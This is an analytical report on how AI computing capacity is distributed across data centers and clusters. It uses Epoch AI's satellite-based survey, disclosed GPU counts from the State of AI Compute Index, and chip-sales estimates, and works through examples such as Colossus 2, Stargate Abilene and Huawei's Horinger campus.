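The fitted growth rate is a factor of 3.3 a year, or a doubling every seven months. This rate is uncertain because there are few records and each is an estimate. Epoch AI assumes an 80% chance that a record holder's true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate and its opening date within three months. In 1,000 simulations with such random errors, the growth rate was 2.3 at the 5th percentile and 5.1 at the 95th. The older rate of 2.5 is inside that range, so growth may not have accelerated. Still, the largest site is ahead of the forecast by Pilz and colleagues, who extrapolated to 500,000 H100e for June 2026.

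The world stock has grown about as fast. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that global AI computing capacity also doubles every seven months. If both rates are right, the largest site's share has stayed about the same. Three direct comparisons point the same way:

| Date | Largest site (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
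| March 2025 | 200,000 | 5–11 million | 2–4% |
| November 2025 | 370,000 | 15 million | 2.5% |
| End of March 2026 | 690,000 | 20.2 million | 3.4% |

The first stock figure follows from the old dataset's estimated coverage. The second is Epoch AI's estimate of chips delivered by late 2025, and the third is its estimate of chips sold through 2025, allowing three months for installation. There is no clear sign that the largest site's share has risen. The apparent rise in the last row depends on the date, because New Carlisle had expanded only about a week before that date. Until then, the largest site had 490,000 H100e, or 2.4% of the same stock.

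The largest site's share of the world stock may soon fall. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. If the world stock kept doubling every seven months while the largest site stayed the same size for 15 months, that site's share would drop by more than three quarters.

The share of the world total at sites above a fixed size can rise quickly while the largest site's share stays constant, because more sites pass that size as they grow, even if no site's own share increases. In August 2024, no known site had more than 100,000 H100e, so the known share above that size was zero.

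The same growth has made clusters of 10,000 chips ordinary. They were rare in 2019, when Summit led with 28,000. According to the old dataset, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have had 69% of the leader's computing capacity in June 2022 and 41% in June 2024. It would have had 5% in March 2025, and it now has less than 1% of Colossus 2's. NVIDIA's reference design for 10,368 B300s has the computing capacity of about 24,000 H100s, so a standard configuration now nearly matches the Meta cluster that led the dataset in June 2024.

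## Epoch AI's satellite survey of large data centers

In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a survey of AI data centers that relies on satellite images, building permits and company documents. Satellite images can reveal large clusters that companies haven't announced, because the cooling equipment is usually visible from above. The survey began with 13 American campuses and had grown to 99 sites by late November 2026. It is the best public evidence on how much computing the largest sites have.

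### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers first get a site's rough location from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media. They also find some sites by chance while studying others. For example, they found Amazon and Microsoft buildings in Ohio while looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus campus. After reading a newspaper report, they searched images of Madison County, Mississippi, and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings there as Amazon's by their resemblance to the company's buildings in Indiana.

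A data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so the researchers look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. Free low-resolution images are good enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or finer.

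Permits help where local governments publish them. Backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so an owner normally needs an air permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. The generators' combined power often matches the whole site's peak demand, but at the largest sites it is increasingly well below that.

### From cooling equipment to H100e

Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For each type of cooler, the model predicts capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space of the unit. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5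 MW. A permit for the building states the water flow, which corresponds to 212 MW under standard conversions.

The next two formulas lead from cooling capacity to the number of chips:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, and the IT overhead is the 14% that Epoch AI adds for the remaining computing equipment. For chips from makers other than NVIDIA, the researchers combine these two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. They infer the type of chip from estimates of what each owner had bought about three months earlier. For example, they assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s. Finally,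 they convert the number of chips to H100e.

If a company has disclosed its chips, the researchers reverse the second formula to calculate power from the chips. They trust this method more than the cooling model, but they can rarely use it.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the whole chain because nobody has disclosed its chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone's buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably hold no powerful AI chips and left them out. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

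The researchers then judged which of the four buildings were running. One image shows water vapor above a cooling tower, and another shows colored ghosts on some fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite records the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists three buildings as operating and the fourth as expected in December. The researchers also multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of the area's racks that are in use, which gives a total of 170 MW for the three buildings.

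Cottier and Bye infer about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened. This works out to 1.5 kW per chip. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs amount to about 80,000 H100e. Including the 910Bs, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In theory, the cooling model could be much further off, because the same unit can have twice or half the predicted capacity, depending on how the owner runs it. In two cases the researchers learned the actual cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right. In others, where they had an independent estimate, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem,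 because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data.

Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a large error in the power estimate. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. Comparing several independent sources helps catch such errors. For each building at Abilene, six estimates of total power, including cooling, range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

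Estimates of computing capacity are less certain than estimates of power because the chip type may also be wrong. For all but the record holders, Epoch AI assumes an 80% chance that the true H100e is within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate, and the same chance that the true opening date is within six months. If these errors were independent, they would largely cancel out in a total, and the sum over the 39 sites operating in June 2026 would have an 80% chance of being within about 10% of the true value. But a wrong assumption about one owner's chips affects all of that owner's sites, so those errors don't cancel out.

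The total could also be too high, because the method measures what a building can support, and the researchers generally assume that the owner has filled it, except at a site like Horinger. In Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data, the notes on Core42's buildings at Lake Mariner, New York, describe a drone video from May 2026 in which no cooling fan moved, but the data list both buildings as operating since March, with 72,000 H100e.

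### The largest sites in late 2026

In late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, the 99 sites had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Not all of them were running. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which reproduces Epoch AI's list of November 18, shows 76 sites in operation and 20 under construction. The five with the most computing capacity were:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
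|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Together they have 4.85 million H100e and 28% of the survey's IT power. The other operating sites average about 150 MW, so the typical site in the survey is large but much smaller than the largest ones.

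The order of the largest sites changes often, and new construction is only part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, still ranks New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and puts Colossus 2 at 946 MW. A slightly later version of the survey covers 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW. The total rose by 600 MW between that version and the one with 99 sites, and Colossus 2 and Prometheus account for about 500 MW of the increase.

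The estimates for Prometheus show how imprecise such rankings can be. In its June data, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100e at the end of May, then the record, and forecast that it would reach a million in October. By mid-November it was no longer in the top five, even though the fifth-largest site, Google's in Pryor, Oklahoma, had only 637,000. Epoch AI must therefore have lowered its estimate for Prometheus before raising it again to 770,000, and Prometheus may never have held the record in May.

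The next generation of campuses will be about twice as large as today's largest. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity in the Epoch AI ranking, at 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, and Amazon plans to expand New Carlisle to 1,925 MW.

### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis, next to an existing building, and began clearing the land in February 2025. To get electricity quickly, the company put natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches satellite images of the turbines, batteries and cooling equipment with a financial filing that gives chip numbers and power for each stage:

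| Date | Chips added | Total H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |

NVIDIA's product names often leave it unclear whether a count refers to single GPUs or to modules with two. The filing gives 210 MW for the servers with the first 110,000 "GB200 processors", or 1.9 kW each, which is about right for one GPU but too low for a module. The filing's "processors" are therefore single GPUs, and Colossus 2 had 440,000 GPUs in June. It has since gained 363,000 H100e, equivalent to about 144,000 GPUs of the newest type, for a total of roughly 580,000 GPUs. In August, Epoch AI expected a third building to bring the site to 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027.

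The cooling equipment is broadly consistent with the filing. In September 2025 the researchers counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and the first cluster started up the following month. Based on the cooling equipment, they estimated about 850 MW of IT power for June 2026, compared with 946 MW based on the chips.

SpaceXAI shares the site with Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and Anthropic, which arranged to use it from June 2026. It is unclear how they divide the chips. A site with over half a million GPUs may therefore be split into several clusters of a few hundred thousand or fewer, and Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

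SpaceXAI also owns the older Colossus 1 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts it at 276,000 H100e and 340 MW. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of it. Epoch AI lists the two sites separately, but counted as one they would have 1.75 million H100e.

### Sites by size

Epoch AI's June data give each site's capacity on particular dates, so the sites can be counted by size. The table uses the latest observation for each site up to June 11, 2026, with one correction. It counts Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei as 32,000 H100e, the later estimate, instead of 130,000.

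| Size of site (H100e) | Operating sites | Combined H100e | Share of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 500,000 | 4 | 2.5 million | 33% |
| 100,000–500,000 | 20 | 4.2 million | 55% |
| 30,000–100,000 | 15 | 0.9 million | 12% |
| Below 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Dated observations are safer for this purpose than the monthly series that Globaia derives from them. *The Build-out*, by Globaia, explains that values between two observations are inferred. For example, the series shows 23,000 H100e at CoreWeave's Dalton site on January 1, 2026, seven weeks before the site opened.

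Sites above 100,000 H100e had 88% of the survey's computing capacity in June. That share would fall to 78% if every site listed between 100,000 and 150,000 were really below 100,000, and rise to 94% if every site listed between 67,000 and 100,000 were really above 100,000. The September data include two Meta sites with 99,545 H100e each and a Google site with 100,556, so small errors could change the number of sites above 100,000.

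By late November at least six sites, the five largest and Pryor, each had more than 500,000 H100e. Together they had 5.5 million. In the September data, each megawatt supported about 1,050 H100e on average, so the survey's 15.7 GW would correspond to about 16.5 million. These six sites therefore still had about a third of the estimated total.

The tail index, which measures how quickly sites become rarer with size, is about 1.1 in the June data, based on 24 sites above 100,000 H100e and 4 above 500,000. Between 30,000 and 100,000 H100e, the index is only 0.4, because the survey has just 39 sites above 30,000.

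The break near 100,000 probably arises because Epoch AI mainly looks for sites that will have at least 100 MW of IT power when complete, and 100 MW of recent NVIDIA chips is about 115,000 to 120,000 H100e. If the index of 1.1 held down to 30,000, there would be about 90 sites above that size. The 50 or so missing from the survey would have about 2.5 million H100e, perhaps a tenth of the world stock at that time.

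This is only a rough guess, because four sites are too few to determine an index. If there were six sites above 500,000 instead of four, the index would be 0.86 and the number of missing sites would be about 30.

### Coverage

Epoch AI estimates coverage by dividing the computing capacity of its sites by a world stock based on chip sales. The estimate has tripled in about a year:

| Date | Sites | Coverage |
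|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | not stated | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 (late November) | 46% |

The first two rows are based on 2.5 million H100e out of 15 million and 5.2 million out of 20.2 million. The September row is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 30% to 79% for the last row, so true coverage could easily have been higher in September than in December.

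Another published figure doesn't fit this series. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported more than 60 sites for July 2026, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world stock of 44 million H100e. But if the stock had doubled every seven months since March, it would have been about 27 million, and 12 million would be 44% of it. The most likely explanation is that the 27% was an older estimate.

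Coverage rose from 15% to 46% both because the known sites grew faster than the world stock and because researchers found sites that already existed, so the rise is not a sign that computing is becoming concentrated in large sites. The sites in the June data grew by more than half, from about 4.9 million H100e at the end of March to 7.6 million on June 11, while the world stock would have grown by about a quarter at its usual pace. Construction at these sites alone would have raised coverage from about 24% to 30%.

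The total also rose because the September data added five newly discovered sites that were already running in June: CoreWeave's in Norway and Dalton, Meta's in Los Lunas, SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta, and one that Nebius runs for Microsoft in New Jersey. Together they have 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* had 75 sites on August 4 and 86 six weeks later.

The coverage figure is more useful as a lower bound on the share of computing in large sites. The smallest site in the September data is SpaceXAI's in Atlanta, with 11,470 H100e, so every site in the data is above 10,000 H100e once complete. Nearly all the computing that the survey covers is in sites already above that size. If the survey covers 46% of the world stock, at least about 46% of the stock is in such sites. The true share must be higher, because Epoch AI has not found some sites of that size and has chosen to leave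 out others. The same bound holds for sites with more than 10,000 chips, because the smallest sites in the data have more than 12,000.

For sites above 100,000 H100e, the corresponding bound is about 40%, if these sites still have 88% of the survey's computing capacity, as they did in June. Neither bound is strict, because at the low end of the coverage interval they would be 30% and 26%, respectively. Both bounds also apply to whole sites, and a site with several tenants may contain much smaller clusters.

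### What the survey misses

The survey's main gap is sites below 100 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that there are many of them and that together they could have a significant share of AI computing. Small data centers get less news coverage and have less conspicuous buildings, so the survey can't provide an upper bound on how much computing they hold. Epoch AI also uses a lower size threshold outside the United States in order to cover more countries, which is why the data include a 41 MW site in Melbourne but probably omit many American sites of that size.

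With some exceptions, the survey also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The chips they held then hardly matter now. If the world stock has doubled every seven months since the end of 2023, chips from that time make up only about 3% of today's stock. A bigger worry is that old data centers may have received new chips. Alibaba upgraded its Zhangbei campus this way, and the researchers noticed only because new chillers appeared outside the buildings.

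Amazon's ordinary data centers are even harder to assess because the cooling model doesn't work on buildings with no obvious fans outside. Yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but until then the survey probably understates Amazon's share.

Missing one of the largest sites would matter more than missing any single small one. Epoch AI thinks that few unknown sites are larger than those it has identified, but admits that it may have missed a large one abroad. That caution is fair, since DayOne's site in Kempas, Malaysia, ranked seventh by IT power on the November 18 list, with 422 MW, but was not in the June data.

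If the survey missed a large site, it seems most likely to be in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and closely examined several of the top candidates. They concluded that only two of those, VNET's site in Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000 H100e. Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when they compared the two, and has 5.5% now that Colossus 2 has grown. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

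Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to the estimates that Cottier and Bye use, and only about 11% of them went to Horinger. The other 800,000 or so, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, may be in a few other large campuses or in hundreds of small installations.

Estimates for Chinese sites are also less stable. In June Epoch AI put Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e, which made it one of the 25 largest sites in the data. By September the estimate had fallen to 31,885, although the opening dates of the site's two halves had not changed. This fourfold revision is far larger than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives as the usual error in power. In the September data, the site is filled with H20s. At 169 MW, chips like the H100 would have given about 117,000 H100e, so a change in the assumed chip explains most of the difference. Export controls and secrecy make it difficult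 to know which chips a Chinese company has installed, and satellite images do little to show this.

Horinger has about 113,000 AI chips, so like Zhangbei it is above a threshold of 100,000 chips but below one of 100,000 H100e.

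## Clusters that companies and governments have disclosed

Satellite surveys are weakest on sites below about 100 MW, and disclosures can fill part of that gap. For example, a drug company may announce a cluster of 1,000 chips that nobody would identify from satellite images. The State of AI Compute Index, which accompanies an annual report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, collects such disclosures. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) gives the evidence for each entry as of October 1, 2026. The entries range from 16 GPUs in Gadi, an Australian research machine, to 550,000 at Colossus 2.

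### What the index counts

The index covers only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. It has separate charts for the A100, the Hopper generation (H100, H200 and GH200), the B200 and B300, and the Grace-Blackwell systems (GB200 and GB300), which combine GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors. It counts a rack of 72 GPUs as 72 GPUs. It omits Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators, along with the sites that rely on them. State of AI also excludes Grace-Blackwell chips bound for China.

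The editors list each entry under the owner or operator of the chips to avoid double counting. The GPUs at Abilene count as Oracle's, and OpenAI appears only in a separate chart of what AI companies have rented or ordered. The editors also mark each entry as "deployed" (in operation), "installing" (on its way into service) or "announced" (ordered or planned). They give a number only if a primary source does, so the GPUs that Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out through their ordinary cloud services are mostly missing.

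Sorting by generation splits some owners' holdings. SoftBank has about 2,000 GPUs of the A100's generation, 4,000 Hoppers, just over 4,000 B200s and 1,224 GB200s, for a total of about 11,000. If they were all in one place, SoftBank would have an installation of more than 10,000 chips that no single chart would show.

### The Hopper generation as a worked example

The Hopper chart is the easiest to analyze because that generation is nearly all installed. Only one listed system is still being installed, an addition of 1,328 H100s to the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, and none is merely announced. The three Hopper chips also have the same peak speed, so the number of GPUs is close to the number of H100e.

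Without the Leonardo addition, the list has 25 deployed entries with 484,984 GPUs. The eight largest are:

| Entry | Owner or operator | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| Cortex | Tesla | about 66,000 |
| GenAI clusters | Meta | 49,152 |
| One unnamed cluster | CoreWeave | 42,000 |
| Voltage Park | Voltage Park | 24,000 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich research center, Germany | 23,536 |
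| Eagle | Microsoft | 14,400 |
| Alps | CSCS, Switzerland | 10,752 |

Grouping all 25 entries by size gives this distribution:

| Size of entry | Entries | GPUs | Share of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 1 | 200,000 | 41.2% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 7 | 229,840 | 47.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 15 | 54,216 | 11.2% |
| Under 1,000 | 2 | 928 | 0.2% |

Entries with 10,000 or more GPUs account for 88.6% of all the GPUs listed. Colossus 1 is the only entry with more than 100,000.

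Meta's entry combines two equal clusters, and other entries may also cover more than one installation. ChronoScale keeps its 6,144 H100s in rented data centers in Colorado, Minnesota and Utah. The list doesn't show whether Voltage Park's 24,000 H100s are in one place. Tesla's figure is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may differ.

These problems hardly affect the table. If we split Meta's entry into two equal parts and ChronoScale's into three, every part stays in the same size band as the original entry. Voltage Park could change the table more, because if its GPUs were in several sites with fewer than 10,000 each, the share in installations of 10,000 or more would drop from 88.6% to 83.7%.

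The tail index depends on the size range. One entry has at least 100,000 GPUs, eight have at least 10,000 and 23 have at least 1,000. That gives an index of 0.90 between 10,000 and 100,000 GPUs but only 0.46 between 1,000 and 10,000. If the index were 0.90 across both ranges, 64 entries would have at least 1,000 GPUs. The satellite survey has a similar break near 100,000 H100e, probably because of how Epoch AI chooses sites. The break here more likely comes from what owners choose to announce. However, the index of 0.90 is very uncertain because only one entry has at least 100,000 GPUs.

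The list is still growing even though the Hopper build-out has almost stopped. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs on July 1 and about 24,000 more in October. Only two of the 25 entries have a 2026 start date, and together they have 3,288 GPUs, so most of the increase probably came from systems that were already running when the editors found them.

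### What the Hopper list leaves out

NVIDIA had produced an estimated 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. The list's 485,000 GPUs are 11–19% of that, and actual coverage is lower because production continued in 2025. Google, Amazon and Oracle have no Hopper entries, and Microsoft's only Hopper entry is Eagle.

Meta reportedly owned 350,000 H100s at the end of 2024, about 300,000 more than the list includes for it. If the missing ones were all in clusters of 10,000 or more, adding them would raise the share in such clusters from 89% to 93%. If they were all in smaller clusters, the share would fall to 55%. Neither extreme is likely, but Meta's undisclosed GPUs alone are enough to make the 89% a poor estimate for the world.

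The index omits some large clusters that became known by other routes. SpaceXAI's 11,000 H100s in Atlanta would be the eighth-largest entry. According to Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, Business Insider reported the number from documents that the company submitted to a local development authority. The index also omits some clusters of newer chips, including one at a former bitcoin mine in Texas. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates that the site has 253,000 H100e, or roughly 100,000 GPUs if they are B200s, as Epoch AI assumes.

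The 25 entries therefore show only how disclosed clusters are distributed. Public owners usually publish exact numbers, and the biggest private clusters attract attention even if their owners don't want it, but a company with 3,000 H100s may have no reason to mention them. Ten of the 15 entries between 1,000 and 10,000 GPUs belong to public or nonprofit institutions, which have 54% of the GPUs in that band but only 15% of those in the band from 10,000 to 100,000. Public institutions do tend to build machines of a few thousand chips, but a difference this large suggests that many company clusters of the same size are missing.

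### Clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips

The disclosures are more useful for showing what installations of this size are like. Isambard-AI, a British research machine in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s. Denmark's Gefion has 1,528 H100s. It serves as a national machine, but the charitable Novo Nordisk Foundation owns 85% of the company behind it and a state investment fund owns the rest. Sweden, France, Spain, Singapore, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia have Hopper machines in the same size range.

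Companies outside the technology industry also own such clusters. Eli Lilly, the American drug maker, has 1,016 B300s in Indianapolis. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks at one of the trading firm's Texas sites. The firm had to add liquid cooling to the building for the racks, and it connected the equipment with about 8,000 km of optical fiber.

That cluster is only part of Jane Street's computing. BeBeez reports that the firm already has tens of thousands of GPUs running and expects to have hundreds of thousands, though these may include chips it rents. Ron Minsky, who co-leads its technology group, said in May 2026 that the firm can't get enough electricity in one place and needs data centers in many locations. So a company that owns a very large number of chips may still have mostly medium-sized installations.

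An owner's total can hide smaller installations. For example, the Swiss drug company Roche (2026) announced 2,176 GPUs on its own premises "across the United States and Europe". If there are three or more sites, they average at most about 725 GPUs, and some or all of them have fewer than 1,000. Roche's total exceeds 3,500 if it includes rented cloud capacity, but the index correctly counts that capacity under its owners.

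Regional clouds account for many of the other systems. These are companies that rent out GPUs mainly in their own country or region:

| Operator | Location | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta | India | 8,192 H100 |
| NHN Cloud | South Korea | 7,656 B200 |
| Firebird | Armenia | 6,144 B200 |
| Nebius | Israel | 4,000 B200 |
| Kakao | South Korea | 2,040 B200 |
| E2E Networks | India | 1,024 B200 |

These clusters are not clearly separate from the national machines. The South Korean government procured 6,120 of NHN's GPUs, in two clusters, and all 2,040 of Kakao's. NHN has about 1,536 more for its own use, so its entry also combines several groups of chips.

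Several clusters in this range have exactly 4,608 GPUs. NVIDIA's own Eos has that many H100s, and eight units of the company's newer reference design for B300s contain the same number of GPUs. The British cloud company Nscale has a cluster of this size in Iceland, with 64 racks of 72 GPUs, and Microsoft built one for OpenAI.

Jane Street's and Firebird's clusters are medium-sized by number of chips, but each has as much computing capacity as a Hopper cluster of 10,000 or more GPUs. Jane Street's 4,032 GB300s amount to about 10,200 H100e, and Firebird's 6,144 B200s to about 14,000. Isambard-AI has more GPUs than Jane Street's cluster but only about half its capacity.

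### How reliable the disclosures are

Securities filings are usually the best evidence that chips exist, because investors can sue a company over false statements in them. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed in 2026 before the company went public, distinguishes the 220,000 GPUs already online at Colossus 2 from at least 220,000 more that the company expected to add. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* supports that expectation. By mid-June 2026, the site had enough generating capacity for its cooling equipment and about 900 MW of computing equipment, more than the roughly 830 MW needed for the servers in all stages combined.

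In its filing, SpaceX reports a "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each needs, including its share of the rest of the server. The company states that this measures installed capacity, not actual consumption. The figure for the two Colossus sites was 1.0 GW at the end of March, while Epoch AI's estimates for the sites in April total 830 MW. The filing doesn't give enough detail to explain the difference, but some of the installed chips may not have been running yet.

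Smaller companies' filings sometimes show whether customers are paying for chips, which is a better test of whether the chips are running. WhiteFiber, an American cloud company, reported that 384 of its B200s began earning revenue in January 2026. Nscale lists its Portuguese site, with over 12,600 GB300s, as "active", which it defines as online and earning revenue. But filings also include plans that may have slipped. One of Nscale's contracts called for service from 2,304 GB200s in Norway to start in August 2025, and State of AI found no confirmation that it did.

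Posts by engineers carry less legal weight than filings but can be better evidence that the chips form one cluster, because an owner's total in a filing doesn't show whether the chips work together. CoreWeave used 8,192 GB300s for a result in MLPerf, a public benchmark for AI hardware, so those GPUs must have been networked and working together. Nscale likewise ran tests across all 64 racks in Iceland.

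An executive's social media post is weaker evidence, but the largest entry in the index depends on one. On September 25, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. These 550,000 GPUs outnumber all the Hopper GPUs in the index. Musk's count for Colossus 1 has held up fairly well. Epoch AI used his breakdown of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200-type GPUs, which totals 230,000, and when Anthropic rented the site, it reported over 220,000.

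Musk's schedules need more caution. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the additions would bring the company's total in operation to 1.44 million, including 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 550,000 at Colossus 2. State of AI counts only 440,000 of the additions as announced, because the last 220,000 were conditional. Even without those 220,000, Colossus 2 would have had 990,000 GPUs by the end of November if the plan had stayed on time, but Epoch AI's estimate for late November corresponds to only about 580,000.

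### Delivered and running

Executives can be liable for misleading investors on earnings calls, as they can be in filings, but they tend to use looser terms on calls. In September 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in the quarter from June to August. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes him as adding that six of the eight buildings had "been delivered to the customer".

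A customer may not have finished testing delivered GPUs and put them to work, so State of AI lists at least 131,000 GPUs at Abilene as installing and none as deployed. This is a safe way to classify disclosures, but the zero can't be accurate. Magouyrk mentioned on the same call that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at the site, so a large number of GPUs must already have been running.

The 131,000 also covers only one quarter's deliveries. It was 1.9 times the previous quarter's figure, which was therefore about 69,000, for a total of 200,000 over the two quarters. Six buildings with about 50,000 GPUs each would hold 300,000. The same call can be read to mean that Abilene had anywhere from no confirmed running GPUs to about 300,000.

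Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI cloud customers in that quarter, so more than half went to places other than Abilene. The index lists no other Oracle clusters, which leaves at least about 169,000 GPUs at sites of unknown size. That is more than a third of the number in the whole Hopper table.

Chips that have been running may have to stop if a site loses some of its cooling. In September 2025, SpaceXAI removed some of the chillers at Colossus 1 while adding cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e until November, although the chips were presumably still there.

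### How announcements inflate the largest sites

Counting announced GPUs as if they existed would be a much bigger mistake. On July 1, 2026, the Grace-Blackwell chart listed 100,128 GPUs as deployed, 308,640 as installing and 1.66 million as announced, so just under 5% of the total was deployed.

Most of the rest was in very large projects. Air Street Press names seven programs of at least 100,000 GPUs that were announced or installing:

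| Program | GPUs |
|---|---|
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | up to 600,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | 450,000 |
| South Korea's national program | 260,000 |
| Nscale for Microsoft | 200,000 |
| Colossus 2, US | about 110,000 |
| Argonne National Laboratory, US | 110,000 |
| Stargate Norway | 100,000 |

Together, these entries of 100,000 or more account for 1.83 million GPUs, or 88% of all the announced and deployed GPUs in the chart. The share is zero if only deployed GPUs are counted. There were 100,128 of those, including 8,192 at CoreWeave and 13,800 at the French AI company Mistral, so no single entry could have reached 100,000.

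The chart was out of date on Colossus 2. It listed about 110,000 GPUs there as still being installed, but SpaceX had already reported 220,000 online. Counting those 110,000 as deployed raises the deployed share of the chart's GPUs from 5% to about 15%, and the share of deployed GPUs in entries of more than 100,000 from zero to 69%. One correction has this much effect because so few sites are that large.

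The July edition of State of AI Report listed Mistral's cluster as live, which raised its total of deployed GPUs from 86,328 to more than 100,000. In October, the report moved the cluster back to "installing" because nobody had confirmed that it was operating.

Several of the big announcements are not plans for a single site. South Korea's 260,000 GPUs are a national total for the government and companies such as Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and include some workstation-class server GPUs. The government's share is up to 50,000, starting with 13,000. HUMAIN's first phase is 18,000 GB300s, 3% of its maximum. At Argonne, 100,000 of the GPUs are for one system and 10,000 for another, and both systems were still being planned.

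## Chip sales and ownership as a limit on small sites

Sales figures cover chips at all sites, including those that satellite surveys and disclosures miss. If a few giant companies own most of the computing capacity ever sold and keep it at large sites, little can be left for small ones. This reasoning gives an upper limit on the capacity at small sites without anyone having to find them, but it assumes that the giant companies use large sites.

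### From revenue to chips

NVIDIA rarely publishes how many chips it has sold, but it reports revenue every quarter. Epoch AI therefore estimates sales of each type of chip by dividing revenue by price:

number of chips = (revenue from AI computing hardware × share from that chip) / average price of that chip

NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing, excluding networking equipment, was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. The researchers subtract a few percent for software and cloud services. They estimate each chip's share of the revenue from what executives tell investors, and its price from press reports and analysts. The price is hard to estimate because NVIDIA sells some chips alone and others in complete servers. For an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, they use a range of $25,000 to $32,000.

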